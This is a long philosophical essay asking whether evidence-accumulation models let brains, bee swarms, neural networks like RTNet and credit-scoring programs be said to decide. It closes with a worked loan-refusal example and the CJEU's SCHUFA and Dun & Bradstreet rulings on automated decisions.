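| Drift v | Threshold a | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11.9% | 3.05 |

Doubling the threshold cuts the errors from about 12 per cent to under 2 per cent, but the decision takes two and a half times as long. People make the same trade-off between speed and accuracy when someone tells them to hurry or to be careful. Weaker evidence also slows the decision. If the drift halves, she must double the threshold to keep her error rate at 12 per cent, and the decision then takes four times as long.

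When v is zero, the evidence favours neither answer, and the total varies randomly until it reaches one of the two thresholds, after a mean time of a²/s². The system therefore always reaches an answer, even without a reason to prefer one. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms, it picks by the same procedure that it uses to choose.

### Monkeys watching dots

Neuroscientists have looked for this running total in the brain. In *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex*, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome (2001) trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting and to answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from single neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain. Each neuron they studied fires before the eyes move to a particular place, and they put one of the targets there. As the monkey watched the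 dots, the neuron's firing rate rose if the monkey was going to choose that target and fell if it was going to choose the other. The rate rose faster when more of the dots moved together, as one would expect if it reflected a running total of the evidence.

In a later experiment, Jamie Roitman and Shadlen (2002) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. Just before the eyes moved to the neuron's target, its firing reached about the same level whether the motion had been strong or weak, so that level looks like a threshold.

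These recordings show that the neurons' activity follows the pattern in the model, but not that it produces the choice. When Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced the region with a drug, their monkeys judged the motion about as well as before. Silencing an area that responds to visual motion made their judgements much worse. Kenneth Latimer and colleagues (2015) questioned whether the activity climbs smoothly within a single trial. The smooth climb appears when experimenters average over many trials, and sudden jumps at different moments would produce the same average. In Latimer and colleagues' analysis, jumps described most of the neurons better than a gradual climb did, though other researchers have disputed this.

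The drug experiment matters more to a functionalist. If this region's activity only reflects accumulation elsewhere, the region does not fill the role, however closely its firing tracks the total.

### Swarms choosing a home

In spring, several thousand worker honeybees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest search for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other scouts where the cavity is and recruits them to visit.

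*On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues, 2009) compares this process with models of the primate brain. In both, separate populations of neurons or insects accumulate evidence for the alternatives, and the first population to reach a threshold determines the outcome. A higher threshold makes either system slower but more accurate. The paper argues that colonies may be able to make statistically optimal decisions, as simple models of the brain do under certain settings. The drift-diffusion model is the standard of comparison because, when the evidence has a constant strength, no procedure with the same error rate is faster on average. A University of Bristol summary adds that the units differ greatly, since a neuron is much simpler than an insect.

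Many models of the brain also include cross-inhibition, in which each population suppresses the others in proportion to its own activity. In a model that Marius Usher and James McClelland published in 2001, the populations also leak, which means they gradually lose the evidence they have accumulated. If leakage and inhibition balance, the difference between two populations behaves like the single total x.

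Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, looked for cross-inhibition among bees because it is so important in the neural models. They found a signal that could produce it, in which a scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for a fraction of a second. A single signal seldom has an immediate effect, but the dancer becomes more likely to stop as signals accumulate. A scout that stops dancing for a site soon stops visiting it. The team recorded 109 dances on three swarms and found that the signals clustered towards the end, even in long dances. They inferred that the signals cause the dances to end, because long dances would have attracted many signals midway through if signals and endings had both simply become more likely over time.

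For the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nesting cavities and set out two identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. In two further swarms that were given only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the same phase, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. But once one group of scouts had reached a quorum and the swarm was preparing to fly, dancers received stop signals from both colours roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each.

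Seeley and colleagues used these observations to derive equations that suggest what the stop signal does. In Marshall and colleagues' earlier model, bees converted one another directly from one site to the other. If the sites are equally good and commitment decays even slightly, a swarm that works this way deadlocks permanently, because whichever site is ahead loses more scouts to its rival. The swarm also deadlocks if scouts aim stop signals at all dancers alike. If they aim the signals mainly at the rival site's dancers, and do so often enough, the deadlock breaks and the swarm settles on one site at random. If one site is better by enough, the equations predict that the swarm will converge on it. The comparison between brains and swarms therefore held up under closer observation, but the account of how bees compete had to change.

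Only two swarms chose between two boxes, and the boxes were identical, so the experiment couldn't test whether swarms find the better one. But it provides evidence about what happens inside a swarm as well as what the swarm chooses, because observers can watch individual scouts signal to one another. This is much harder to do with neurons.

### A network that looks more than once

Unlike brains and bee swarms, an ordinary image-recognition network performs the same amount of computation on an easy picture as on a hard one, and it gives the same answer every time it is given the same picture. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Farshad Rafiei, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev, 2024) describes a network that differs in both respects. RTNet learns distributions of connection strengths in training. It processes each image repeatedly, drawing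 new strengths at random from these distributions each time, so its output varies from one pass to the next. A further component adds up the evidence for each possible answer until one total reaches a threshold. Hard images take more passes because they produce weaker or more conflicting evidence.

The researchers compared RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits obscured by visual noise and said how confident they were. RTNet reproduced familiar features of human behaviour, including the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Its accuracy, response times and confidence on individual images correlated with those of the participants, and it did better overall than the other networks they tested.

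RTNet's designers added the accumulator and its threshold to a network that had already learned to recognise digits. Anyone can therefore read the program and confirm that RTNet accumulates evidence, but the part that selects an answer did not come from machine learning. Later work gave training a larger role. In *RTify* (2024), Yu-Ang Cheng, Ivan Felipe Rodriguez and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose internal states develop over several steps, so that the number of steps matched human response times. They also trained a version to balance speed and accuracy without using human data, and its response times still resembled people's.

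### Whether a shared model justifies a shared verb

Researchers say that people, flies and swarms all "decide". The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), argues that this usage can be literal. On her account, a mathematical model has a structure, such as a set of equations, and a construal, which specifies what the symbols stand for. Scientists can try to extend a model to a new domain, but they cannot choose whether the data will fit. The drift-diffusion model came from experiments on people and turned out to apply to fruit flies. Researchers have linked differences in the speed and accuracy of flies' choices to mutations in a family of genes associated with cognitive deficits in humans. Figdor regards such a fit as strong but provisional evidence that flies have the capacity the model describes, whether or not they seem similar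 to people.

She adapts a familiar argument for the existence of other minds:

1. Decision-making processes cause my choices.
2. Scientists have a quantitative model of decision-making that fits my choices and those of others.
3. Either the model has the same construal for the others, or I am unique and it needs a different one for them.
4. The first hypothesis is better because it explains every case.
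5. So the others probably have decision-making processes too.

The "others" include fruit flies. Figdor limits her claim to living things, but she has said that this limit is empirical and may be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence.

One reader, Tony Wagstaff, objected that a person can always decline to act on the result of a decision procedure, while a mechanism has no choice. In his view, a computer carries out decision processes that its designers decided on. Figdor answered that if a decision is genuine only when the agent also decides whether to act on it, every decision requires another one. This regress resembles the one that Arpaly and Schroeder found in the demand for prior deliberation. Wagstaff denied the regress, since a person can cancel a decision without deciding endlessly. But the power to cancel does not obviously separate living things from machines, because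 a program can also include a step that checks its output and can withhold it.

Another objection, which the philosophers Max Bennett and Peter Hacker have raised against neuroscientists, is that only a whole animal can decide, not its parts. Figdor borrows a reply from the philosopher Elliott Sober, that something can engage in the same activity as its parts, just as planets and atomic nuclei both rotate. If she is right, a swarm can decide on a home even though each scout also makes decisions. Putnam ruled out the possibility that a whole and its parts could both feel pain, but only by stipulation.

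Figdor's third premise is harder to defend. She illustrates the extension of models with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. The equations have also been useful for modelling wages and jobs, but economists carried over only their structure, not the construal that one quantity preys on the other.

The drift-diffusion model also applies to a grain of pollen in a narrow tube of slowly flowing water. The current carries the grain downstream, collisions with water molecules jostle it at random, and it leaves the tube at whichever end it reaches first. The equation for x describes the grain's position, and the formula for errors gives the proportion of grains that leave at the upstream end. The grain doesn't decide anything, because its position is not evidence about anything. For "decide" to apply to a system that the model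 describes, x must carry information about the options, and its arrival at a threshold must control what the system does next.

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) make a related point about computation. One can describe digestion as a function with undigested food as its input and digested food as its output, but this is a poor reason to regard the stomach as a computer. Describing a system with a model does not show that the system does what the model's terms suggest.

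Systems that uncontroversially select between options may do so by different processes. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, studied ants that can choose a nest either alone or as a colony. Lone ants choose worse as the number of options grows, while colonies are less affected. The researchers therefore tested two models. In one, the ant or colony compares the options directly, so choosing between two nests should take longer than accepting one. In the other, it assesses each option separately. An observer who recorded only which nest was chosen could not tell which process the ant or colony had used.

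In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) propose another model of what brains and colonies have in common. Each unit answers only yes or no, and some units require a better option than others before they answer yes. A better option gets more yes votes, so a majority vote selects it. They argue that colonies of one ant species choose this way. If both models predict that a colony will usually choose the better nest, its doing so is not evidence for one model over the other.

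Figdor's argument is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. Observers have seen the competing populations of bees and the signals between them, and RTNet's designers built its accumulator themselves. In flies, a good fit to speed and accuracy is not enough to establish the mechanism, though the genetic evidence is a start.

### Matching people's choices without matching their process

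Matching human choices is weaker evidence of a shared process in language models, which can reproduce those choices because they have learned from so many of them. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. They reported that it predicted human behaviour across many tasks, and that its internal states became more aligned with human brain activity after this training. They proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

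Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that such claims rest on an "ascription fallacy", which is inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. Centaur was trained to match human responses, so it is unsurprising that it does. Many different internal organisations could produce the same responses.

To test how much the agreement shows, they used a laboratory game. The player chooses a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then chooses an alien, who may hand over treasure. They gave five general-purpose language models reference material about the game's structure but no special training on human choices. For each of 300 decisions, they asked each model for an answer 150 times and counted how often it matched the person's choice. The models came close to Centaur's fit. The comparison is only approximate, because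 Centaur's score came directly from the probabilities it assigned to each choice, while the others' scores came from repeated sampling. They also report that a procedure could reach high similarity to people's brain scans without examining a model's internal states.

Da Pelo and colleagues then scored Centaur's structure against what psychologists believe people do in this game: update their estimates after each reward, use knowledge of where each spaceship tends to go, and hold information in a memory of limited capacity. Centaur earned credit only for holding information, which carried a weight of one sixth. The framework divides the functional share of a model's score, here five sixths, by the structural share plus a small constant. The result is about 4.7, and any value above 1 indicates that the model departs from the human mechanism.

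The team uses "functionalism" for the view that equivalent inputs and outputs are enough, a view closer to behaviourism. A functionalist in Putnam's sense can agree that Centaur's predictions do not establish how it chooses.

A functionalist might still dispute the scoring. Centaur failed the requirement of learning from feedback because its parameters stay fixed while it plays. But its input includes the whole history of the game, and an internal state computed from that history could play the role of an updated estimate. Requiring the change to occur in the parameters specifies a realiser instead of a role. To test whether such a state exists, researchers would have to examine and alter the network's internal activity, as others have done with chess programs.

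The framework also measures how far a model can explain *human* cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues compare current AI systems to aeroplanes, which fly by different mechanisms from birds. A low score is evidence that Centaur does not decide as people do, but it may still decide in some other way, just as an aeroplane still flies.

### Whether the realisers are different enough, or too different

Even if researchers proved that a brain and a swarm both accumulate evidence up to a threshold, philosophers could still disagree about whether the two realise the same mental kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaegwon Kim (1992) argued that scientists individuate kinds by their causal powers, and that each instance of a mental kind has exactly the causal powers of its physical realiser. Instances whose realisers have different powers therefore belong to different kinds. Kim's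 best-known example is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Geologists who had tested only jadeite could not assume that their results held for nephrite. Similarly, psychologists might not be able to assume that their findings about human decisions hold for swarms.

The philosopher Colin Klein raised a similar worry about brittleness in 2008. Most of what materials scientists discover about brittle steel does not carry over to brittle glass. If "decision" is like "brittle", the word is useful, but most findings about one system that makes decisions will not carry over to another.

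The relation between threshold, speed and accuracy holds mathematically for anything that satisfies the equation, including the grain of pollen. Cross-inhibition is therefore a more telling example of a generalisation that carries over from one realiser to another. Seeley and colleagues looked for it in swarms because they knew it was important in models of the brain, and they found it. Knowing about a feature of one realiser thus helped them find the same feature in another, which Kim's argument gave no reason to expect.

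This success opens multiple realisation to the opposite objection, that the realisers are not different enough. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because the metals are alike in the properties that matter for pulling corks. If two realisers share most of the properties that matter to the function, they do not really differ, but if they share few, the only generalisations that cover both are dull ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

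Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned this into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems must perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to the sameness of the function, so that the systems are "differently the same". The realisers must also vary more than the function itself does. Simple eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects pass the test. Polger and Shapiro denied that a well-known experiment on ferrets does. Experimenters had rerouted the animals' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see with it, but significantly less well than normal ferrets, so the function had changed along with the realiser.

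Brains and swarms are a borderline case under this test. A head-butt and an inhibitory synapse look very different, but each affects the decision only by suppressing the rival population. Described that way, the difference between them is like the difference between steel and aluminium. RTNet may be a better candidate for multiple realisation. Its noise comes from fresh draws of its connection strengths, and its evidence comes from repeated passes over the same unchanging image, whereas a swarm's evidence comes from visits by different scouts. These differences help to explain how each system reaches a total to compare with a threshold. How large they are depends on how finely one describes the process, and critics of multiple realisation have complained that its defenders describe brains in much finer detail than minds.

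The case for machine decisions does not depend on whether the swarm and the brain count as an example of multiple realisation. If they share a single mechanism in two materials, a machine could share it too. Kim's objection would weaken the case, since he would deny that the systems belong to one kind. Anyone who uses results about brains to draw conclusions about a network therefore needs evidence that both have the relevant mechanism.

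### How function limits the choice of material

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts functionalism but doubts that minds could have many realisers in practice. A thing's function limits what it can be made of. A working corkscrew can't be made of butter, and a brain performs far more functions at once than a corkscrew. Neurons do more than exchange all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Diffusing gases such as nitric oxide affect them, support cells called astrocytes help regulate their connections, and the processes that keep cells alive are entangled with those that carry information. A substitute that duplicated all of this might have to be very like a brain.

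Speed is one of the constraints. The Seeley swarms took hours to make the kind of choice that a monkey watching dots makes in about a second. A swarm could not replace the monkey's visual system, because the dots would be gone before it reached a threshold. If a role includes how quickly the system must respond to its surroundings, the swarm and the visual system fill different roles, even though the equations that describe them have the same form.

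But Cao's doubts concern the whole collection of a typical brain's functions. She is agnostic or even optimistic about alternative realisers of a very specific capacity studied under restricted conditions, since fewer properties of the brain matter there. Judging the direction of dots, or telling a noisy 3 from an 8, is such a capacity. Her argument is therefore compatible with RTNet realising a perceptual decision, but it casts doubt on any claim that a machine reproduces a person's whole psychology.

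Cao also warns against confusing a process with its output. A chess machine can announce its move on a screen, by voice or by pushing a piece, and players will accept any of these because they can translate between them. This shows that the output can take many forms, but it doesn't show that the process producing it can also take many forms.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about neural networks, which they consider the most plausible artificial realisations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. But they too think the details of a realiser matter. They distinguish two claims that are often made together. They think multiple realisability supports the claim that mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds. They think it does not follow that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying the brain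 or any artificial counterpart.

Their example is a person who knows nothing about chess and tries to work out the rules by watching. A pawn can be plastic or a coconut, so its material does not make it a pawn. But if all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, that is a good clue that they move the same way. People who already know the rules can ignore such clues. Scientists who study decisions do not know the rules, so the details of a realiser can help them work out what the role is.

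McGrath and Russin add that people use "implementation" in two ways. In the strict sense, the system must follow a complete specification written beforehand. In the looser sense common in cognitive science, the specification is a sketch, and a system that implements it may show that the sketch was wrong. For example, Marshall and colleagues began with a sketch of competing populations, and observing bees, one realiser of it, showed that direct conversion between sites was the wrong way to fill it in.

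### Which sense of "decision" the model captures

A system that fits the drift-diffusion model under the right interpretation makes selections, because its output depends on which threshold the accumulated evidence reaches. The process does not require deliberation in Shepherd's sense, because it can run without recombining representations or calling them up unprompted.

The model also covers the first half of commitment, the point at which weighing ends. Whether the second half follows, in which the resulting state guides behaviour, depends on the system. Once the scouts for one site reach a quorum, the swarm commits itself to that site. It stops recruiting, and its members warm up their flight muscles and set off together. People can revise a decision of this kind even after they begin to act on it. Arbora Resulaj and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge the direction of moving dots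 and report it by moving a handle, and some changed course after they had started. The researchers proposed that evidence still being processed when the movement began continued to add to the total. RTNet names a digit and then starts afresh with the next image. Its answer guides nothing it does afterwards, so it selects without committing itself.

Making a practical decision takes more than weighing evidence up to a threshold. The person watching the dots has to work out what is true, so her answer resembles the surgeon's diagnosis rather than the surgeon's choice to operate. A swarm's problem is closer to a practical one, because a cavity's quality is a good reason to live there, and better cavities attract more dancing. But the equations describe only how strongly each site attracts scouts, and they would be true whether or not the swarm had intentions.

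Where the threshold should be set depends on how much delay a more reliable answer is worth. The model takes the value of a as given. In experiments on people, an instruction to be quick or careful influences it, and in RTNet the designers set it. A person who realises that her answer matters a great deal, and so looks for longer, has raised her threshold for a reason. The formulas predict how much slower and more accurate she will become, but they do not describe how she weighed the risk of a mistake against the delay.

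## A credit score and the rule that turns it into a refusal

In lending, mistakes cost money, so a lender can calculate where the threshold for refusing a loan should be. One can also see exactly where the machine learning system's prediction ends and the lender's treatment of the applicant begins.

### From the application form to the refusal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and a computer handles the application without human help. The program is a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. Here the categories are borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. The program's inputs, or features, are a few facts about her: she has missed one payment in the past two years, spends 30 per cent of her income on existing debts, and has been in her job for eight years.

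A common kind of classifier, logistic regression, combines the features into a single total, z. In this invented example, the total starts at −2.6. The missed payment adds 0.9, the debts add 0.3 for each tenth of her income, and each year in the job subtracts 0.15:

z = −2.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.2 = −2.0

Nobody picked these weights by hand. A training program adjusted them until the predictions fitted the bank's records of past borrowers as closely as possible. A standard formula then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

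p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.0)) ≈ 0.12

The bank treats this as a 12 per cent chance that she will default. To get from there to a loan or a refusal, it needs a decision rule, and a simple one is to lend whenever lending makes money on average. If the bank gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when she defaults, the expected value of lending is

(1 − p)G − pL

If the bank gains €500 when she repays and loses €5,000 when she does not, lending to her is worth 0.88 × 500 − 0.12 × 5,000, or −€160 on average, and the program refuses. If she offers her car as security, which cuts the loss to €3,000 and changes nothing else, the expected value becomes 440 − 360, or +€80, and she gets the loan.

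The rule amounts to a threshold, since lending pays only if p is below G/(G + L):

| Loss on default | Break-even chance of default | Value of lending at 12% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 9.1% | −€160 | Refusal |
| €3,000 | 14.3% | +€80 | Loan |

The same prediction leads to opposite outcomes because her 12 per cent lies between the two thresholds.

This arithmetic assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 12 in every 100 applicants with her score default. Many scores are not calibrated. *Decisions* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook on data science, describes a classifier whose scores between 0.5 and 0.75 corresponded to actual probabilities of roughly 75 to 90 per cent. A bank that treated such scores as probabilities would be applying a sensible rule to inaccurate estimates of default.

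### Predicting a default and refusing a loan

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that researchers should keep prediction and decision separate. A prediction estimates something unknown about a person, and a decision uses that estimate, nearly always together with other considerations such as the interest rate or the bank's business strategy. Different departments, or even different companies, often handle the two. The paper's main claim is that a prediction alone cannot treat anyone unfairly, because it affects people only through a rule for acting on it. Even if the bank must also treat different groups fairly, only the decision rule has to change, and a calibrated score is still the most useful thing the modeller can supply.

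*Decisions* gives a medical example that shows the gap between the steps more plainly, because the number of options differs from the number of possibilities. A patient either has a disease or does not, but the doctor has three treatments. With the mild one, the patient loses four years of life if she has the disease and none if she does not. With the intensive one, she loses none if she has it and four years if she does not. With the intermediate one, she loses a year either way. If the chance of disease is 60 per cent, the average loss is 2.4 years with the mild treatment, 1.6 with the intensive one, and 1 with the intermediate one. The intermediate treatment is therefore best, even though the patient probably has the disease. The intensive treatment becomes best only when the chance is above 75 per cent. If a network outputs only "disease present", the doctor cannot tell which treatment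 is best.

Yet the same chapter argues that such a network does choose something. If several labels are compatible with the program's information about a case and it outputs just one, it has chosen among them internally. Which label it should output depends on how probable each one is and how bad each kind of error would be. A classifier that outputs the more probable label will mark anyone with less than a 50 per cent chance of default as "will repay", which is the right cut-off only if the two errors are equally costly. An applicant with a 40 per cent chance of default would get that label, even though, with a possible loss of €5,000, the bank would lose €1,700 on average by lending to her. Anyone who lends on the basis of such labels is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the two errors cost the same.

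This is a good argument that classifiers select, provided that something further depends on the label. The chapter also concludes that the program must, at least approximately, be calculating probabilities and maximising expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood). This stronger conclusion does not follow, because a program could copy the label of the most similar past borrower without representing a probability or a cost. An observer could work out which costs would make the program's labels optimal, but the program would not have done that calculation. Similarly, the drift-diffusion equation can be true of a grain of pollen, although pollen does not weigh evidence.

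Scantamburlo and colleagues concede that classification can be seen as a special type of decision-making, but argue that deciding, in the ethically relevant sense, involves acting on people and changing their situation. The label "will default" also differs from a refusal in direction of fit, since only the label is mistaken if the applicant repays.

Engineers can, however, build a system with no separate prediction. In the example, lending breaks even when z equals the natural logarithm of G/L, which is −2.30 if the loss is €5,000. If an engineer adds 2.30 to the starting value, the program can refuse whenever the new total is positive. The applicant's total becomes 0.30, and the program refuses her as before. The starting value now includes the bank's costs, and someone inspecting the program would find no probability and no threshold other than zero.

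Lending can also be automated in other ways. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes between software that applies rules people wrote, software that learns to imitate people's past judgements, and software that learns to predict an outcome. The program in the example predicts an outcome. If the bank had instead trained a model on its loan officers' approvals and refusals, the model would output "refuse" directly. It might contain no estimate of default or of the bank's losses, although the officers' sense of both would have shaped its training examples. One could still call its output a prediction of what an officer would have done. Predicting and deciding are still different, but a machine does not always have a separate part for each.

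### Procedures, judges and judgement

Robin Hill, a computer scientist with an affiliation in philosophy, thinks it both false and harmful to say that algorithms make decisions. She traces the mistake to two uses of the word "algorithm". Computer scientists use it for a procedure with a fixed series of steps that does not depend on context, which she calls the *i-algorithm*, for "imperative structure". The public uses it for a mysterious agent that turns down loans and parole requests, which she calls the *j-algorithm*, for "judge". This supposed judge is really a package that includes the procedure, the data, the choice of features, the ranking of options and the way staff interpret and apply the result. Hill considers the procedure itself free of prejudice, so when a package treats people unfairly, she finds the fault in the other parts, which are up to people.

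In the loan example, the i-algorithm is the instruction to multiply, add, convert and compare. It includes no weights, and a hospital could use the same steps to predict which patients will return. Hill is surely right that it decides nothing about loans, because an abstract procedure does nothing. But a functionalist who claims that a machine decides means a running system with particular weights, which is closer to Hill's package than to her procedure.

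In a separate argument about the package, she says that neural networks and old-fashioned expert systems both rank options by features drawn from past cases. A network's features are diffuse and hard to identify, but she argues that this does not give it a greater capacity for judgement than an expert system that lists its features openly. This is a fair warning against inferring judgement from complexity, but it leaves open what judgement requires, and so whether some other trained system could have it.

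Hill argues that saying algorithms decide does harm because it gives excuses to the people who develop, sell and use these systems. The danger is real, but the claim could serve as an excuse even if it were true, since a bank's managers would be just as keen to say that their software decides if it really did.

*Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* (2020), a blog post, makes the broader claim that computation can *never* make a decision. It presents decision as distinctly human, though conditioned by algorithmic choices that are themselves political. Even if a credit-scoring program does very little, that doesn't show that no computation can decide. Anyone defending this claim must explain what people have that no computation could have, and a functionalist will ask whether this is a role or a material.

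One traditional candidate is judgement, as opposed to calculation. In a 1971 piece on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the Vietnam War, Hannah Arendt complained that the officials who ran the war calculated when they should have judged. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and prominent critic of artificial intelligence, took up the contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Part of the idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who distinguished applying a given rule to a case from starting with a case and looking for a rule or purpose that helps us understand it.

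The bank's program only applies a given rule, and it does so more mechanically than a person would. A football referee applying the handball rule has to interpret words such as "deliberate", but the program has nothing to interpret because people have already turned every term into a number. For instance, they had to decide whether a borrower three months behind has defaulted or is merely late. The program cannot assess whether their definition serves the bank's purposes, and its output means nothing until somebody connects it to a loan. On this view, calculation depends on judgement rather than replacing it, both when people design the system and when they use the result.

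Credit scoring does calculate without judging, but a decision does not require judgment. In Arendt's own example, officials who calculate without judging can still decide to continue a war. She complained that they decided badly, which assumes that they made a decision.

### Who refused the applicant

The applicant's refusal could be attributed to the model, the threshold, the lender's policy or the whole arrangement. Asking what would have changed the outcome does not rule any of these out. Without the missed payment, her total would have been −2.9 and her chance of default about 5 per cent, so the bank would have lent. It would also have lent if its threshold had been 14.3 per cent, or if training had produced different weights. Selection therefore belongs to the model and the rule together, because neither determines an outcome for her without the other.

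In *AI as Mediator*, Bob Williamson (2021) focuses on the people who set up such arrangements. Suppose that, after getting drenched too often, he decides to take an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30 per cent chance of rain. Each morning he checks his phone and follows the rule. Williamson argues that the phone has not taken over his autonomy, because he chose the rule and accepted its risk. If he gets wet, he is responsible, and blaming the phone would be absurd. Likewise, a person or group commissioned the chain of technology behind every consequential use of AI. He sees an advantage in this kind of delegation, because people can evaluate and improve an explicit rule, which they can't do when someone "just decides" each morning.

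Williamson may be right about who is responsible but wrong about who decides. A manager who lets her deputy hire staff is answerable for the appointments, but the deputy makes them. Williamson himself says that he has delegated the final decision to a machine. Anyone who claims that the machine makes no decision has to show how it differs from the deputy. It isn't enough to point out that somebody commissioned the machine, because somebody appointed the deputy too.

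Replacing the program with a clerk shows the difference. The clerk adds up the same figures by hand, compares the total with a printed threshold and stamps the form. She fills the same role in the bank as the program, and she has a human brain, yet most people would hesitate to say that she decided to refuse the loan. She decided, at most, to follow her instructions. So people can doubt that the program makes a practical decision without being prejudiced against silicon, because the role is too narrow to involve one, whether a person or a program fills it.

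If the bank now lets the clerk set the threshold aside for a good reason, the role changes. The applicant might explain that the missed payment was the bank's own error. The clerk could recognise this as a reason to lend even though the form has no box for it, but the program could not. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example from a system that determined whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-funded carer. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Somebody who understood the purpose of the question, and had the discretion to act on it, could have corrected this.

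The bank's credit committee made a practical decision if it weighed the likely losses and adopted the threshold for that reason. It also made a commitment, since the threshold guides the bank until the committee revises it. But the committee decided on a rule without considering this applicant, and it may never learn that she exists. The arrangement may therefore have selected a refusal for her without anyone or anything making a practical decision about *her*. According to the textbook chapter, automation often leaves this impression of a decision "made by no one", which makes it harder to find someone to hold accountable. The chapter adds that even before computers, lending seldom depended on one person's discretion, because banks relied on formal procedures that many employees carried out. The program in the example replaces part of a bureaucracy, and comparing it with a single deliberating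 loan officer makes it look more like a mind than it is.

### When a court called a score a decision

European judges have had to answer a practical version of this question. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness and supplies the scores to businesses. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the others have. A lender turned down a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

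According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent. If that figure is read as her chance of repaying, the imaginary bank would expect to gain about €9 by lending to her if a default would cost it €3,000, and to lose about €272 if a default would cost it €5,000. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its business customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and on appeal a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

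The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Companies that rely on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

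In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score, as SCHUFA does, is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that the term may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges considered the concept broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments. No one disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

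The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires for people subject to automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it would generally not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score. Treating the score as preparation would therefore let companies escape the law by dividing the process between them. The case then went back to Wiesbaden, where, as the law firm Michalsons explains, the remaining issue was whether German law provided a valid exemption for scoring.

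Genicot welcomes the ruling but sees a difficulty. The same score might count as a decision if one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not if another bank treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how its customers will use the score. Employers and insurers use credit scores too. He points to US law, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used.

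The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula was not enough. They suggested that it might be sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It would be useful for the applicant in the example to know that she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

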